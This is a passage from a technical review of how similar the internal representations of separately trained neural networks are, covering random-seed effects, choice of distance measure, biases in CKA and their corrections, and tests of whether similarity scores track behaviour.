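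The 45 values for a layer are not independent, because each network takes part in nine pairs. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) applied the same design of ten seeds and 45 pairs to language models, and accounted for this by repeating the calculation ten times, leaving out a different network each time.

### Another seed compared with other images

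To judge the size of the seed effect, Mehrer and colleagues compared it with the effect of changing the training images. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves with the same ten classes but different images, and trained five networks on each half. Changing the images while keeping the starting weights the same reduced consistency about as much as changing only the seed.

Differences between seeds matter for any claim that deep layers are specific to a dataset. If two networks trained on different datasets differ in their late layers, some of that difference would probably have appeared even if both had trained on the same dataset from different seeds. Comparing two seeds on one dataset serves as a control, like the selffer control in a transfer test, because it shows how much of the difference arises without a change of task.

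### What the distance measure changes

The figures so far use correlation distance, which was the usual choice in neuroscience when Mehrer and colleagues wrote. It is one minus the correlation between two images' activations, so it ignores how strong the activations are overall. If one image gives activations (1, 2, 3) and another gives (2, 4, 6), their correlation distance is 0, while their Euclidean distance is 3.7.

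For the same networks and images, replacing correlation distance with Euclidean distance raised consistency in the last layer of All-CNN-C from 0.44 to 0.74. The share of variation that two networks do not have in common fell from 56% to 26%, so more than half of the apparent disagreement depended on the choice of distance.

Consistency between seeds dropped considerably with depth under correlation distance, cosine distance, Euclidean distance, Euclidean distance between activations scaled to length 1, and the difference in overall strength. Deep layers therefore differ more between seeds than early ones, but how much more depends on the measure, so neither 44% nor 74% is the definitive figure. The higher figure isn't necessarily better, because, as Mehrer and colleagues point out, differences in overall strength can overshadow subtler differences in pattern. Consistency fell again when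 they scaled the activations to remove differences in strength.

Correlation distance may also register differences between layers that don't matter to the network. Before comparing two images, it subtracts from each image's activations their average over all units, and rotating the activations changes this average. Two layers that are identical apart from a rotation can therefore have different RDMs. Subtracting each unit's average over all images, as CKA does, should reduce this problem, but it raised consistency only slightly.

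### Category centres and single images

To find the source of the disagreement, Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for the 100 test images of each class and compared only the ten averages, which have 45 distances between them. The results for the last layer of All-CNN-C were:

| Distance used in the RDM | All 1,000 images | Ten category centres |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.44 | 0.88 |
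| Euclidean | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Under either distance, two networks largely agree on how the classes are arranged and agree less on where individual images are. Averaging images into class centres removes noise, which might by itself explain the greater agreement on classes. A check used the centres of groups of images drawn at random from all the classes. For these random groups, 95% of the consistency values fell between 0.14 and 0.81, and the consistency for the real classes was above that range.

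They also calculated consistency using only distances between images of the same class, and it fell with depth about as much as overall consistency did. Kornblith and colleagues had also found that CKA gave similar scores within single classes and over all images, though their CKA scores were high and the consistency scores here were low.

Mehrer and colleagues' explanation is that training on labels does not determine these positions. The network has to place every dog where the classifier will label it a dog, but the label is the same whether a particular poodle is closer to a terrier or to a husky. This explains why the positions of single images differ between networks, but not why the class centres are arranged similarly, since the labels don't determine how the classes are arranged either. A network could get every label right with cats as far from dogs as from trucks. Under complete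 neural collapse, all the centres would be equally far apart, so there would be no arrangement left to compare. The arrangement is presumably shared because some classes look more alike than others.

A second analysis is less convincing. For each layer, Mehrer and colleagues computed a category clustering index,

CCI = (across − within) / (across + within),

where "across" is the average distance between images of different classes and "within" the average distance between images of the same class. In the cat and car example, these are 3.3 and 2, so the index is 0.25 in both networks. Over the layers of All-CNN-C, the index correlated at −0.92 with consistency, so the layers that separated the classes best differed most between seeds. But this correlation rests on only nine layers, and clustering rises with depth while consistency falls. Anything else that changes steadily with depth would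 correlate with consistency about as strongly.

### Dropout

If training does not determine the positions of individual images in a network's representation, an extra constraint during training might make networks more alike. Mehrer and colleagues tested this idea with dropout, which switches off each unit with a fixed probability at every training step. They trained ten instances of All-CNN-C at each of nine dropout levels from 0 to 0.8.

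Dropout during training raised consistency in the last layer from 44% to a maximum of 64.7%, at a dropout probability of 0.6. Leaving dropout on during testing as well, and averaging ten representational dissimilarity matrices for each network, raised it to 67.8%. At a probability of 0.8, consistency fell because the category centres became less consistent (0.74, compared with 0.88 without dropout).

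Dropout also increased clustering. Up to a dropout probability of 0.6, agreement between seeds rose as clusters tightened, whereas in the comparison of layers it fell. Clustering alone therefore can't explain why deep layers differ between seeds.

Mehrer and colleagues suggest that dropout helps by drawing images closer to their category centres, which already agree across networks. In the cat and car example, moving every image halfway towards the centre of its category raises the consistency from 0.52 to 0.98. Which cat is nearer to which car still differs completely between the two networks, but these differences now make up a much smaller part of the distances. This effect may explain some of the gain from dropout. It may also explain the recovery at AlexNet's penultimate layer, though Mehrer and colleagues did not test this.

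### Differences that appear early and last

Mehrer and colleagues also followed the last layer of All-CNN-C through its 350 epochs of training. Consistency was high after the first epoch and then fell. From about epoch 50, each network's representation was fairly stable and resembled that network's later representations more than any other network's. Across epochs, consistency and test accuracy correlated at −0.91.

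They conclude that training increases the differences between networks. The consistency scores do fall with training, but high consistency after one epoch need not mean that the networks had learned the same things. Networks with random weights already share part of their representation, because similar pictures produce similar activations even in random filters. Training replaces some of this shared representation with features that depend more on the seed.

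*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Runs that differed only in seed developed markedly different maps of their fifth layer early in pretraining, and the differences lasted until the end. The evidence is a gallery of plots, which the paper presents as a qualitative illustration.

### Repeating the seed experiment

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) is the most direct recent counterpart to the 2020 experiment. Chen and Bonner trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on Tiny ImageNet, changing only the starting weights. They split each layer's activations into principal components and used linear regression to predict each component from the activations of each of the other 19 networks. A component's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values, so it is near 1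 if the component can be predicted accurately from almost any of the other networks.

Of 36,596 components, most scored close to 0, and a small group scored close to 1. As in the 2020 result, networks with different seeds shared some structure and differed in the rest. But Chen and Bonner found no strong effect of depth. The scores were spread similarly in every layer they sampled, and some components of the deepest layers were highly universal.

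Mehrer and colleagues compared each layer with the same layer in another network, and directions with large variation counted most. Chen and Bonner gave every component equal weight, regardless of how much it varied, and ran the regression on all sampled layers of the other network at once. A feature that appears at layer 10 in one network and at layer 14 in another would therefore lower consistency but could still have a universality near 1. Chen and Bonner also kept only each channel's highest activation over the image, which removed differences in position. Their result shows that deep layers contain some features that reappear with every seed, but not that the deep layers as a whole are as alike as the early ones.

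*Visual perception of liquids* (2020) reports closer agreement among 100 networks of one design, trained with different starting weights and a different order of training images. Their activations were very similar according to CKA, with scores only marginally below 1 in the first layer. CKA is a different index from the one used for All-CNN-C, and the task was narrower than classifying photographs, so this result doesn't contradict the lower All-CNN-C figures.

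### Agreement on categories across many designs

The difference between category centres and single images has since reappeared in a much more varied set of networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared the penultimate layers of 162 vision models that differed in design, training images and training task. They used 22,248 pictures, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

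For each model they built a table of similarities between all the pictures and broke it down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a score of zero or more. One dimension might have high scores for animals and another for red things. They then paired up the dimensions of every two models and measured how well each one recurred. The share of a dimension's variation that lies between kinds of object, rather than among the 12 pictures of one kind, is

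η² = (variation between categories) / (total variation).

Among the 10% of dimensions that recurred most across models, about 78% of the variation was between categories. Among the 10% that recurred least, about 71% was within categories. Over all 8,100 dimensions, the between-category share of variation (η²) had a rank correlation of 0.63 with recurrence. So the dimensions the models share mostly distinguish categories, while those peculiar to one model mostly distinguish images within a category. Mahner and colleagues also found that the peculiar dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity matrix as the shared ones, so they can't be dismissed as faint noise.

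However, networks do not place individual images at random. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated the representations of a group of models to match a common average as closely as possible, then tested them on new images. For 21 supervised vision models, an image's nearest counterpart in another model's representation was the same image, out of 5,000, in 64% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Guessing would succeed in 0.02% of cases.

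Scored image by image, the models agreed more on typical images, close to the centre of their category, than on cluttered or ambiguous ones. Largely the same images had low agreement whether the models were convolutional networks or transformers. At least some of the disagreement over single images therefore depends on the image, and would differ between a test set of clear, typical photographs and a more difficult one.

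### Why equal accuracy leaves room for difference

The ten instances of All-CNN-C were within 1.5 percentage points of each other in accuracy. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom equal performance leaves, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers and no nonlinear step, so its output is

y = W₂W₁x.

As in the argument for SVCCA, the second layer's weights W₂ can undo any invertible linear change to the middle layer's activations W₁x, so networks that compute the same function can have almost any RDM. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits. They altered its middle layer until the activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

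That makes it surprising that trained networks agree as much as they do. Braun and colleagues proved that in the linear network, resistance to noise in the weights determines the RDM, while good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the input do not. The solutions that weight noise harms least all have the same RDM, and they also have the smallest activations and output weights. If ordinary training favours solutions with small weights, as many researchers think, this could be why separately trained networks partly agree. Dropout also adds noise inside the network, so it might favour the same solutions, but Braun and colleagues did not test it.

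### Noise and the number of training images

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, give a formula for how much two networks agree in a similar setting. The correct output is a weighted sum of d input numbers plus random noise. Two linear networks learn the weights from n examples each, and their examples are different. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise, and let α = n/d. After training, the correlation between what the two middle layers represent is

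ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

Each network learns the true weights plus an error from the noise in its own examples. Only the true weights are shared, so agreement rises with S. With twice as many examples as inputs, ρ is 0.5 for S = 1 and 0.83 for S = 5.

For S = 5, ρ falls and then rises as the number of examples grows. It is 0.36 with half as many examples as inputs, 0 with equal numbers, 0.83 with twice as many examples and 0.98 with eleven times as many. The zero occurs at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly. This requires fitting the noise too, which takes large weights that depend on the particular noise in its examples.

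Umar and Laio then trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with between 100 and 25,000 images each, and replaced some of the labels with random ones. They measured agreement in the penultimate layer by how well an image's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which images are near it in the other. Agreement fell as the share of random labels rose and was lowest near the interpolation threshold, though it did not fall to zero in the nonlinear networks trained on artificial data. Networks that performed better did not always agree more closely.

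The paired networks started from the same weights and saw different images, so this is not a test of the random seed. But in results from 2020, changing the images had about the same effect as changing the seed. If seeds behave the same way here, the 44% for All-CNN-C would have changed with a different number of training images or cleaner labels.

### One network or ten in comparisons with the brain

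Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and drawing conclusions from a group of them. Using a group matters more for some layers than for others. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) found that layer 3 of AlexNet best predicted activity in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system. The paper notes that this layer had a consistency above 0.95 in the 2020 results, so another seed would probably have changed little.

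How much the seed matters also depends on the score. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared networks with human brain scans, using five seeds for each of several training methods. In the first stages of the visual cortex, scores had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.006 across seeds, while the gap between untrained and normally trained networks in V1 was 0.031. In the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage, every kind of network scored below 0.01. The seed changed these scores very little, and the choice of test images added much more uncertainty.

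## When the similarity score itself creates or hides a difference

Most comparisons of separately trained networks show agreement falling with depth, but the size of the drop varies. One reason is that some faults in similarity indices affect certain layers more than others. A fault that raises scores in early layers can make networks seem to diverge with depth when they don't, and one that raises scores in late layers can hide a real divergence. Most of the evidence concerns linear CKA.

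### More units than images

Linear CKA can give a high score to two unrelated layers. Suppose X and Y are independent matrices of random standard Gaussian numbers, each with n images and p units. CKA compares XXᵀ with YYᵀ, the matrices of dot products between images. Each diagonal entry is an image's dot product with itself, a sum of p squares that average 1, so it is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0 and its square averages p.

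CKA's numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two tables. The n diagonal entries contribute p² each and the off-diagonal products roughly cancel, which leaves np². The denominator is the sum of the squared entries of one table, which is np² from the diagonal and about n²p from the rest. So

CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n).

With biased centered kernel alignment (CKA), two unrelated layers score 0.91 when compared on 100 images with 1,000 units each, but 0.09 on 1,000 images with 100 units each. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for this score when the layers have different numbers of units. When both have p units and are compared on n images, the formula becomes p/(p + n + 1).

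Real units vary together, which lowers this floor. For Gaussian activations, the same calculation gives γ/(γ + n), where γ is the effective number of dimensions:

γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

and λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. A layer with one direction of variance 9 and nine directions of variance 1 has γ = 18²/90 = 3.6, so its ten directions count as fewer than four.

The bias can make similarity appear to rise or fall with depth, because the number of columns in the activation matrix changes with depth and depends on how researchers build the matrix. If every channel at every position has its own column, early convolutional layers usually have the most columns. If researchers average each channel over the image, there is one column per channel, and the number of channels usually increases with depth. The table shows the score that two unrelated layers would get if all their units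 were independent, which is the worst case.

| Layer | Columns | Score with 1,000 images | Score with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-10, first layer, all positions | 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Tiny-10, smallest later convolution, all positions | 2,304 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 64 channels, averaged over positions | 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 512 channels, averaged over positions | 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

With all positions included, the bias exaggerates the decline in agreement with depth, and with averaged channels it works against the decline.

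Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the bias by comparing a random table of 1,024 images and 1,024 units with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 units. By their formula, ordinary CKA is 0.07 at 10 units and 0.71 at 250,000, while a debiased version stayed at zero. They then compared the layers of two image networks, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, with recordings of human brain activity for the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose over the layers of both networks. It also rose when they shuffled the brain data so that a picture's activations were compared with the brain's response to a different picture, which shows that the curve can rise without any match between the network and the brain.

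A similar distortion may explain a result from a language model. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared DeepSeek-V3's activations for English sentences and their Italian translations. When the researchers joined the activations of the last 20 tokens into one long row, CKA gave very high similarity in the first layers, but two other measures did not. When they averaged the 20 tokens instead, all three measures gave compatible curves. Joining produces 20 times as many columns as averaging, so sample-size bias is a likely cause of CKA's high early scores.

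The remedy is to leave out the diagonal, because it supplies the whole numerator when the layers are unrelated. Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonals set to zero, ΣK and ΣL the sums of all their entries, and rᵢ and sᵢ the sums of their i-th rows. The debiased numerator is

H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (ΣK)(ΣL) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ rᵢsᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The first term sums the off-diagonal products, and the other two replace subtracting each unit's mean. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It can be negative, and it averages about zero for unrelated layers. Kornblith and colleagues added this version to an update of their 2019 paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that publications continued to use the biased one.

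Debiasing also makes large networks easier to compare. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) could not easily keep every layer's activations for a whole dataset in memory, so they computed the terms of CKA on batches of 256 images and averaged them. Batches this small would have greatly inflated ordinary CKA scores, but the average of the debiased terms converges to the full-dataset value whatever the batch size.

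A stable score still requires enough images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly drew subsets of images and found that linear CKA between vision models was stable with 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mainly on images whose representations are close together, varied slightly more even with 30,000.

### Too few units, and too many layers to choose from

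Debiased CKA corrects for the number of images but not for the number of units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied this problem because brain recordings capture only a few of the neurons in a region. If researchers sample Q units from each of two systems that both have γ effective dimensions, the debiased score is on average about

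CKA / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q),

where CKA is the true value. For two systems with identical 300-dimensional representations and 200 units recorded from each, the score is about 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues correct this by also leaving out the terms in which a unit is paired with itself.

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, so a layer is not a sample in the same sense. But a layer's 64 channels could be treated as 64 draws from all the features that this kind of training might produce. Layers trained from two seeds would then contain different draws, and their similarity score would be lower than that of very wide layers. This could partly explain why wider networks trained from different seeds agree more closely. The same effect would also lower the scores of layers that spread their activity over many dimensions but have few channels.

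Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be completely free of bias, and that the same holds for the squared Procrustes distance. They analyse a related distance instead, which in the notation above is

CKD² = H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L),

after dividing each table of dot products by its number of units and applying Chun and colleagues' correction to the first two terms. This distance has an unbiased estimator, and the bound they prove on its error depends on the numbers of images and units but not on how complex the images are. Unlike CKA, it changes when all of a layer's activations double, so it is not a direct replacement. Xiong and colleagues say that they do not claim it is better than other measures in general.

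A more general remedy is to measure how high unrelated tables score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one table, so that its images no longer match those of the other, and recompute the score. Many shuffles give the range of scores that unrelated tables of this shape would produce. They then set any score below a high percentile of this range to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. The method works with any index, including those without a known debiased formula.

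Gröger and colleagues use shuffling to correct another problem, which arises when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 50-layer networks have 2,500, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct for this, they shuffle the data, find the highest score over all pairs, repeat this many times, and compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

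Calibration changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that representations converge as networks grow, even between image and language models. The trend towards convergence largely disappeared from calibrated indices such as CKA, which depend on all the distances between images. Agreement about which images are each other's nearest neighbours remained. The agreement expected by chance is low, at k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n images, and does not depend on the width of the layer.

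### Both networks receive the same pixels

Shuffling and debiasing test whether two layers are related at all, but even layers with random weights are related if both receive the same images.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed that CKA can score two random networks as more similar than two related trained ones. They compared the first layers of ResNet-18 networks on 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two random networks by adding separate noise to every weight of a network trained on ImageNet, and these scored 0.99 with each other. The original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have far more in common.

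To remove the influence of the pixels, they computed a table K⁰ of similarities between the images themselves and subtracted as much of it as possible from each layer's table K:

K′ = K − αK⁰, where α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².

This value of α makes the remainder K′ as small as possible. An adjustment then removes the remainders' negative eigenvalues, and CKA compares the results. The random pair dropped to 0.43 and the trained pair to 0.72, which puts them in the expected order. With only 20 images and the ordinary CKA formula, sample-size bias may account for some of the 0.99 and some of the remaining 0.43.

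In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared the ImageNet network with 50 ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They made random networks either by adding large noise to the trained weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer, then counted how many of the 50 pairs were significantly more alike than pairs of random networks. The table gives these counts as percentages.

| Block | CKA, against noisy networks | CKA, against shuffled networks | Corrected CKA, against noisy networks | Corrected CKA, against shuffled networks |
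|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shared pixels raise scores most in the shallow layers, so agreement seems to start higher and fall further than it would otherwise. Correcting for them also changes where training on ImageNet and training on CIFAR-10 seem to diverge. With ordinary CKA, the similarity between networks trained on the two datasets stops being distinguishable from that between random networks at block 3 or 4. With the corrected score, this happens at block 5. The zeros in the upper blocks do not prove that the trained networks share nothing there, because a pair also fails the test if random networks resemble each other strongly.

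Cui and colleagues trained five ResNet-18s from different seeds. After the correction, each layer's best match in another network was still the layer in the same position, as in Kornblith and colleagues' 2019 test.

If two first layers both preserve pixel distances, they do represent the images alike, so subtracting K⁰ to correct for the shared pixels removes some real agreement. But the subtraction is useful for finding out whether training made the layers alike. Comparisons with untrained networks by Kornblith and colleagues and by Chowers and Weiss suggest that it did.

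### A few images that dominate the score

Nguyen and colleagues found in 2020 that very deep or very wide ResNets contain a long run of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations according to CKA. They call this run the block structure, and it appears mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. It occurs when the network is large relative to its training set, so narrower networks also develop it when they train on fewer images. Removing some of these layers hardly reduced accuracy.

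The representations within a block look the same because one principal component accounts for most of their variance. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along the principal components uᵢ of X and vⱼ of Y, with each component written as a list of one value per image and scaled to length 1, linear CKA is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

When λ₁ and μ₁ are much larger than the rest, this is close to (u₁ · v₁)², so the score depends on a single direction in each layer.

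Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this direction to a small group of images whose values along it were orders of magnitude above the median. In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, these dominant images had blue backgrounds, while in another that differed only in seed, they had white ones. Plain blue images produced even stronger activations in the first network, as did plain white images in the second. When they left out the 10% most dominant images, the block structure disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one network, leaving out 1% was enough.

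A small calculation shows how much a few images can do. Suppose two networks give identical activations for 1,000 images along 50 directions, each with variance 1. Each network also has one unit that gives 30 for ten images and 0 for the others, but the ten images are different in the two networks. Each shared direction has a sum of squares of 1,000, and the extra unit has about 9,000. So

CKA ≈ (50 × 1,000²) / (50 × 1,000² + 9,000²) ≈ 0.38.

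Without those 20 images, CKA would be 1. If instead the ten images were the same in both networks and the other 50 directions were unrelated, the score would be about 0.62, and 1% of the images would account for almost all of it.

The block structure is mostly in later layers, and the images that dominate it change with the seed, so it lowers the similarity scores between seeds in deep layers. This makes large networks look more divergent with depth than they are for most images. Small networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 do not have a block structure, so it probably did not affect the 2019 comparison of Tiny-10 networks. Representations outside the block were often similar even across networks of different widths and depths.

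The simplest check is to plot the images along the first principal component and recompute the score without the extreme ones. During training, randomly altering the colours of the images reduced the block structure, and penalising the first principal component removed it without harming accuracy on new images. Using another kernel did not solve the problem, though the blocks were strongest with linear CKA.

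### Changing the score without changing the predictions

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found that the CKA score changes when some images' activations all move by the same amount in the same direction. They also altered representations deliberately and in many cases could easily change the score without substantially changing what the network did.

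Suppose a layer's activations for 1,000 images again spread evenly over 50 directions, and we add a 51st unit that gives 10 for a random half of the images and 0 for the other half. If the classifier above gives this unit a weight of zero, every prediction stays the same, but CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.27. If the unit gives 100 instead of 10, CKA is 0.003. CCA is still 1 in both cases, because each old unit is a linear combination of the new layer's units.

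A single unit with large outputs can also raise the score. If two layers are unrelated in their 50 directions, but each has an extra unit that outputs 10 for the same half of the images, their CKA is about 0.93.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect in deep layers. Training on labels pushes groups of images apart, and if two networks both put a wide gap between animals and vehicles, that gap can dominate the CKA score and hide differences in how they arrange the animals. Mehrer and colleagues' comparison of category centres with single images separates agreement between categories from agreement within them, and so does computing CKA within each class. No correction to the formula can show which shifts matter, since that depends on how later layers use them.

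### Does the score follow behaviour?

One way to choose between similarity indices is to check whether they detect changes that affect what a network can do and are unaffected by changes that do not. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, call these properties sensitivity and specificity. They tested CKA, CCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains between two tables of activations after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible.

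Their first tests used BERT, a language model. To test specificity, they compared versions trained from different seeds. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, so changing the seed affected the score more than a large change in depth did. CKA did better on this test.

In one sensitivity test, the principal components of BERT's last layer were deleted, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between models trained from two different seeds. PWCCA reached that point after about 55% of the components were gone, and Procrustes after about 85%. CKA reached it only after 97%, and by then the accuracy of a linear probe for sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%).

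CKA is insensitive to differences in small directions because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. If two layers share the same directions and differ only in their sizes, sᵢ and tᵢ, the squared Procrustes distance is Σ(sᵢ − tᵢ)², while CKA is Σsᵢ²tᵢ² / (√Σsᵢ⁴ · √Σtᵢ⁴). If a direction is a tenth the size of the largest one in both layers, it contributes one ten-thousandth as much to CKA's sums. In deep layers, the largest directions tend to correspond to the classes, so CKA may miss disagreement in all the others.

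Ding and colleagues then collected representations that varied in seed, depth or deleted components, and took the one with the best performance as a reference. They tested whether representations further from the reference also differed more in performance. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that ranking the representations by distance matched ranking them by performance difference exactly.

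| Networks | What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | seed and layer | linear probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT | seed and deleted components | linear probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT | fine-tuning seed | accuracy on out-of-distribution sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-14 | seed and layer | linear probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
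| ResNet-14 | seed and layer | linear probe, SVHN (house numbers) | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14 | seed | accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

PWCCA is missing for the ResNets because their layers had more units than there were images. Ding and colleagues conclude that Procrustes is the most consistent of the three measures because it is seldom far behind the best. But in a later test by Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, Procrustes matched layers correctly much less often than CKA did, so the ranking depends on the test.

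The last row matters most for comparisons of vision networks. One hundred ResNet-14s that differed only in seed varied in their accuracy on noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images. Neither index, computed on ordinary test images, predicted which networks would differ. The range of accuracies may have been too narrow to detect a relationship. Still, a high agreement score between networks trained from two seeds is poor evidence that they will perform equally well on unfamiliar images.

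*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, extends this approach to 24 similarity measures and six tests, with networks for images, language and graphs. The measures include variants of CCA, methods that first rotate or reorder the units of one layer to match the other, and methods such as CKA that compare tables of similarities between images. The benchmark gives separate guidance for each domain, so a measure that does well on language models may not be a good choice for vision networks.

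### Nearly the same predictions from different representations

Testing an index against behaviour assumes that networks which behave alike should have similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, examined this assumption for the last layer. In their models, the probability of label y for image x is

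p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where f(x) is the image's activations in the last layer before the output, g(y) is the label's weights, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Earlier work had proved an identifiability result for such models. If two of them give exactly the same probabilities for every image, and their activations and label weights vary in every direction, then an invertible linear change turns one set of activations into the other.

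Nielsen and colleagues proved that "exactly" cannot be relaxed to "nearly" when the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The reason is that the activations determine the ratios between probabilities, including very small ones:

f(x) · (g(dog) − g(truck)) = log(p(dog | x) / p(truck | x)).

Suppose two networks both give a photograph a 98% probability of being a cat. One gives 1.9% to dog and 0.1% to truck, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between their outputs is only about 0.05, because dog and truck are both unlikely. But the log ratio of dog to truck is 2.9 in the first network and −2.9 in the second, so the image lies towards the dogs in the first and towards the trucks in the second.

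Their proof rearranges the clusters of a whole set of classes in this way, then lengthens the label weights, which makes every prediction more confident. In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the weights' length rose from 3 to 18, while the mean CCA between the two sets of activations stayed at or below 0.001. The activations differ more here than in Braun and colleagues' linear network, where an invertible linear change still connected the middle layers.

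Nielsen and colleagues found a similar case in ordinary training. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last layer so they could plot the activations. Two of the networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of 0.55. In one, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other, between the cars and the horses. Their output distributions were not close either, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The pair shows that networks with nearly equal test loss can have different last layers, but only the constructed models show that this can happen when the predictions are nearly identical.

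With only two units, the ten classes also have to be arranged around a point on a plane, where each has only two neighbours, so many similar classes end up apart. A normal CIFAR-10 classifier has far more units than classes, which breaks the theorem's condition that activations and label weights vary in every direction. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that standard image classifiers may not meet this condition, and that their results do not cover earlier layers. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the freedom the theorem allows may matter less in large networks.

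They also propose a stricter distance between output distributions, which depends on how log probabilities vary over images and labels and gives weight to unlikely labels. Models that are close by this measure are guaranteed to have similar representations, but the guarantee was too loose to be informative for the CIFAR-10 networks.

Whether the position of the trucks should count as a difference therefore depends on what the comparison is for. It matters little to someone who only wants the most likely label. But a linear probe could separate trucks and ships from everything else with one straight line in the first network, where the two classes are neighbours, and could not in the second.

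## Dozens of vision models, three kinds of matching, and unfamiliar images

Researchers can try to convert one network's activations into another's and see how complex the conversion must be, rather than scoring two layers with a similarity index. The two networks have learned the same units if reordering them is enough. But if each unit can be recovered only as a weighted sum of many units in the other network, the networks share information but divide it among their units differently.

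### Single units in four AlexNets

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, started with the strictest kind of matching. They trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. They then ran the validation images through the networks and computed the correlation between every channel in one network and every channel in the same layer of another.

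They paired the channels in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each channel with its most correlated counterpart, so several channels may share the same one. One-to-one matching gives every channel its own partner and maximizes the total correlation across all pairs. The two methods produced the same pairings for most of the well-matched channels.

Li and colleagues also trained a layer that predicts each channel of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, to test whether channels without a good partner could at least be recovered from several others. An error of about 0.5 means the prediction is nearly worthless.

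| Layer | Channels | Channels with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 | Error when predicting from all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
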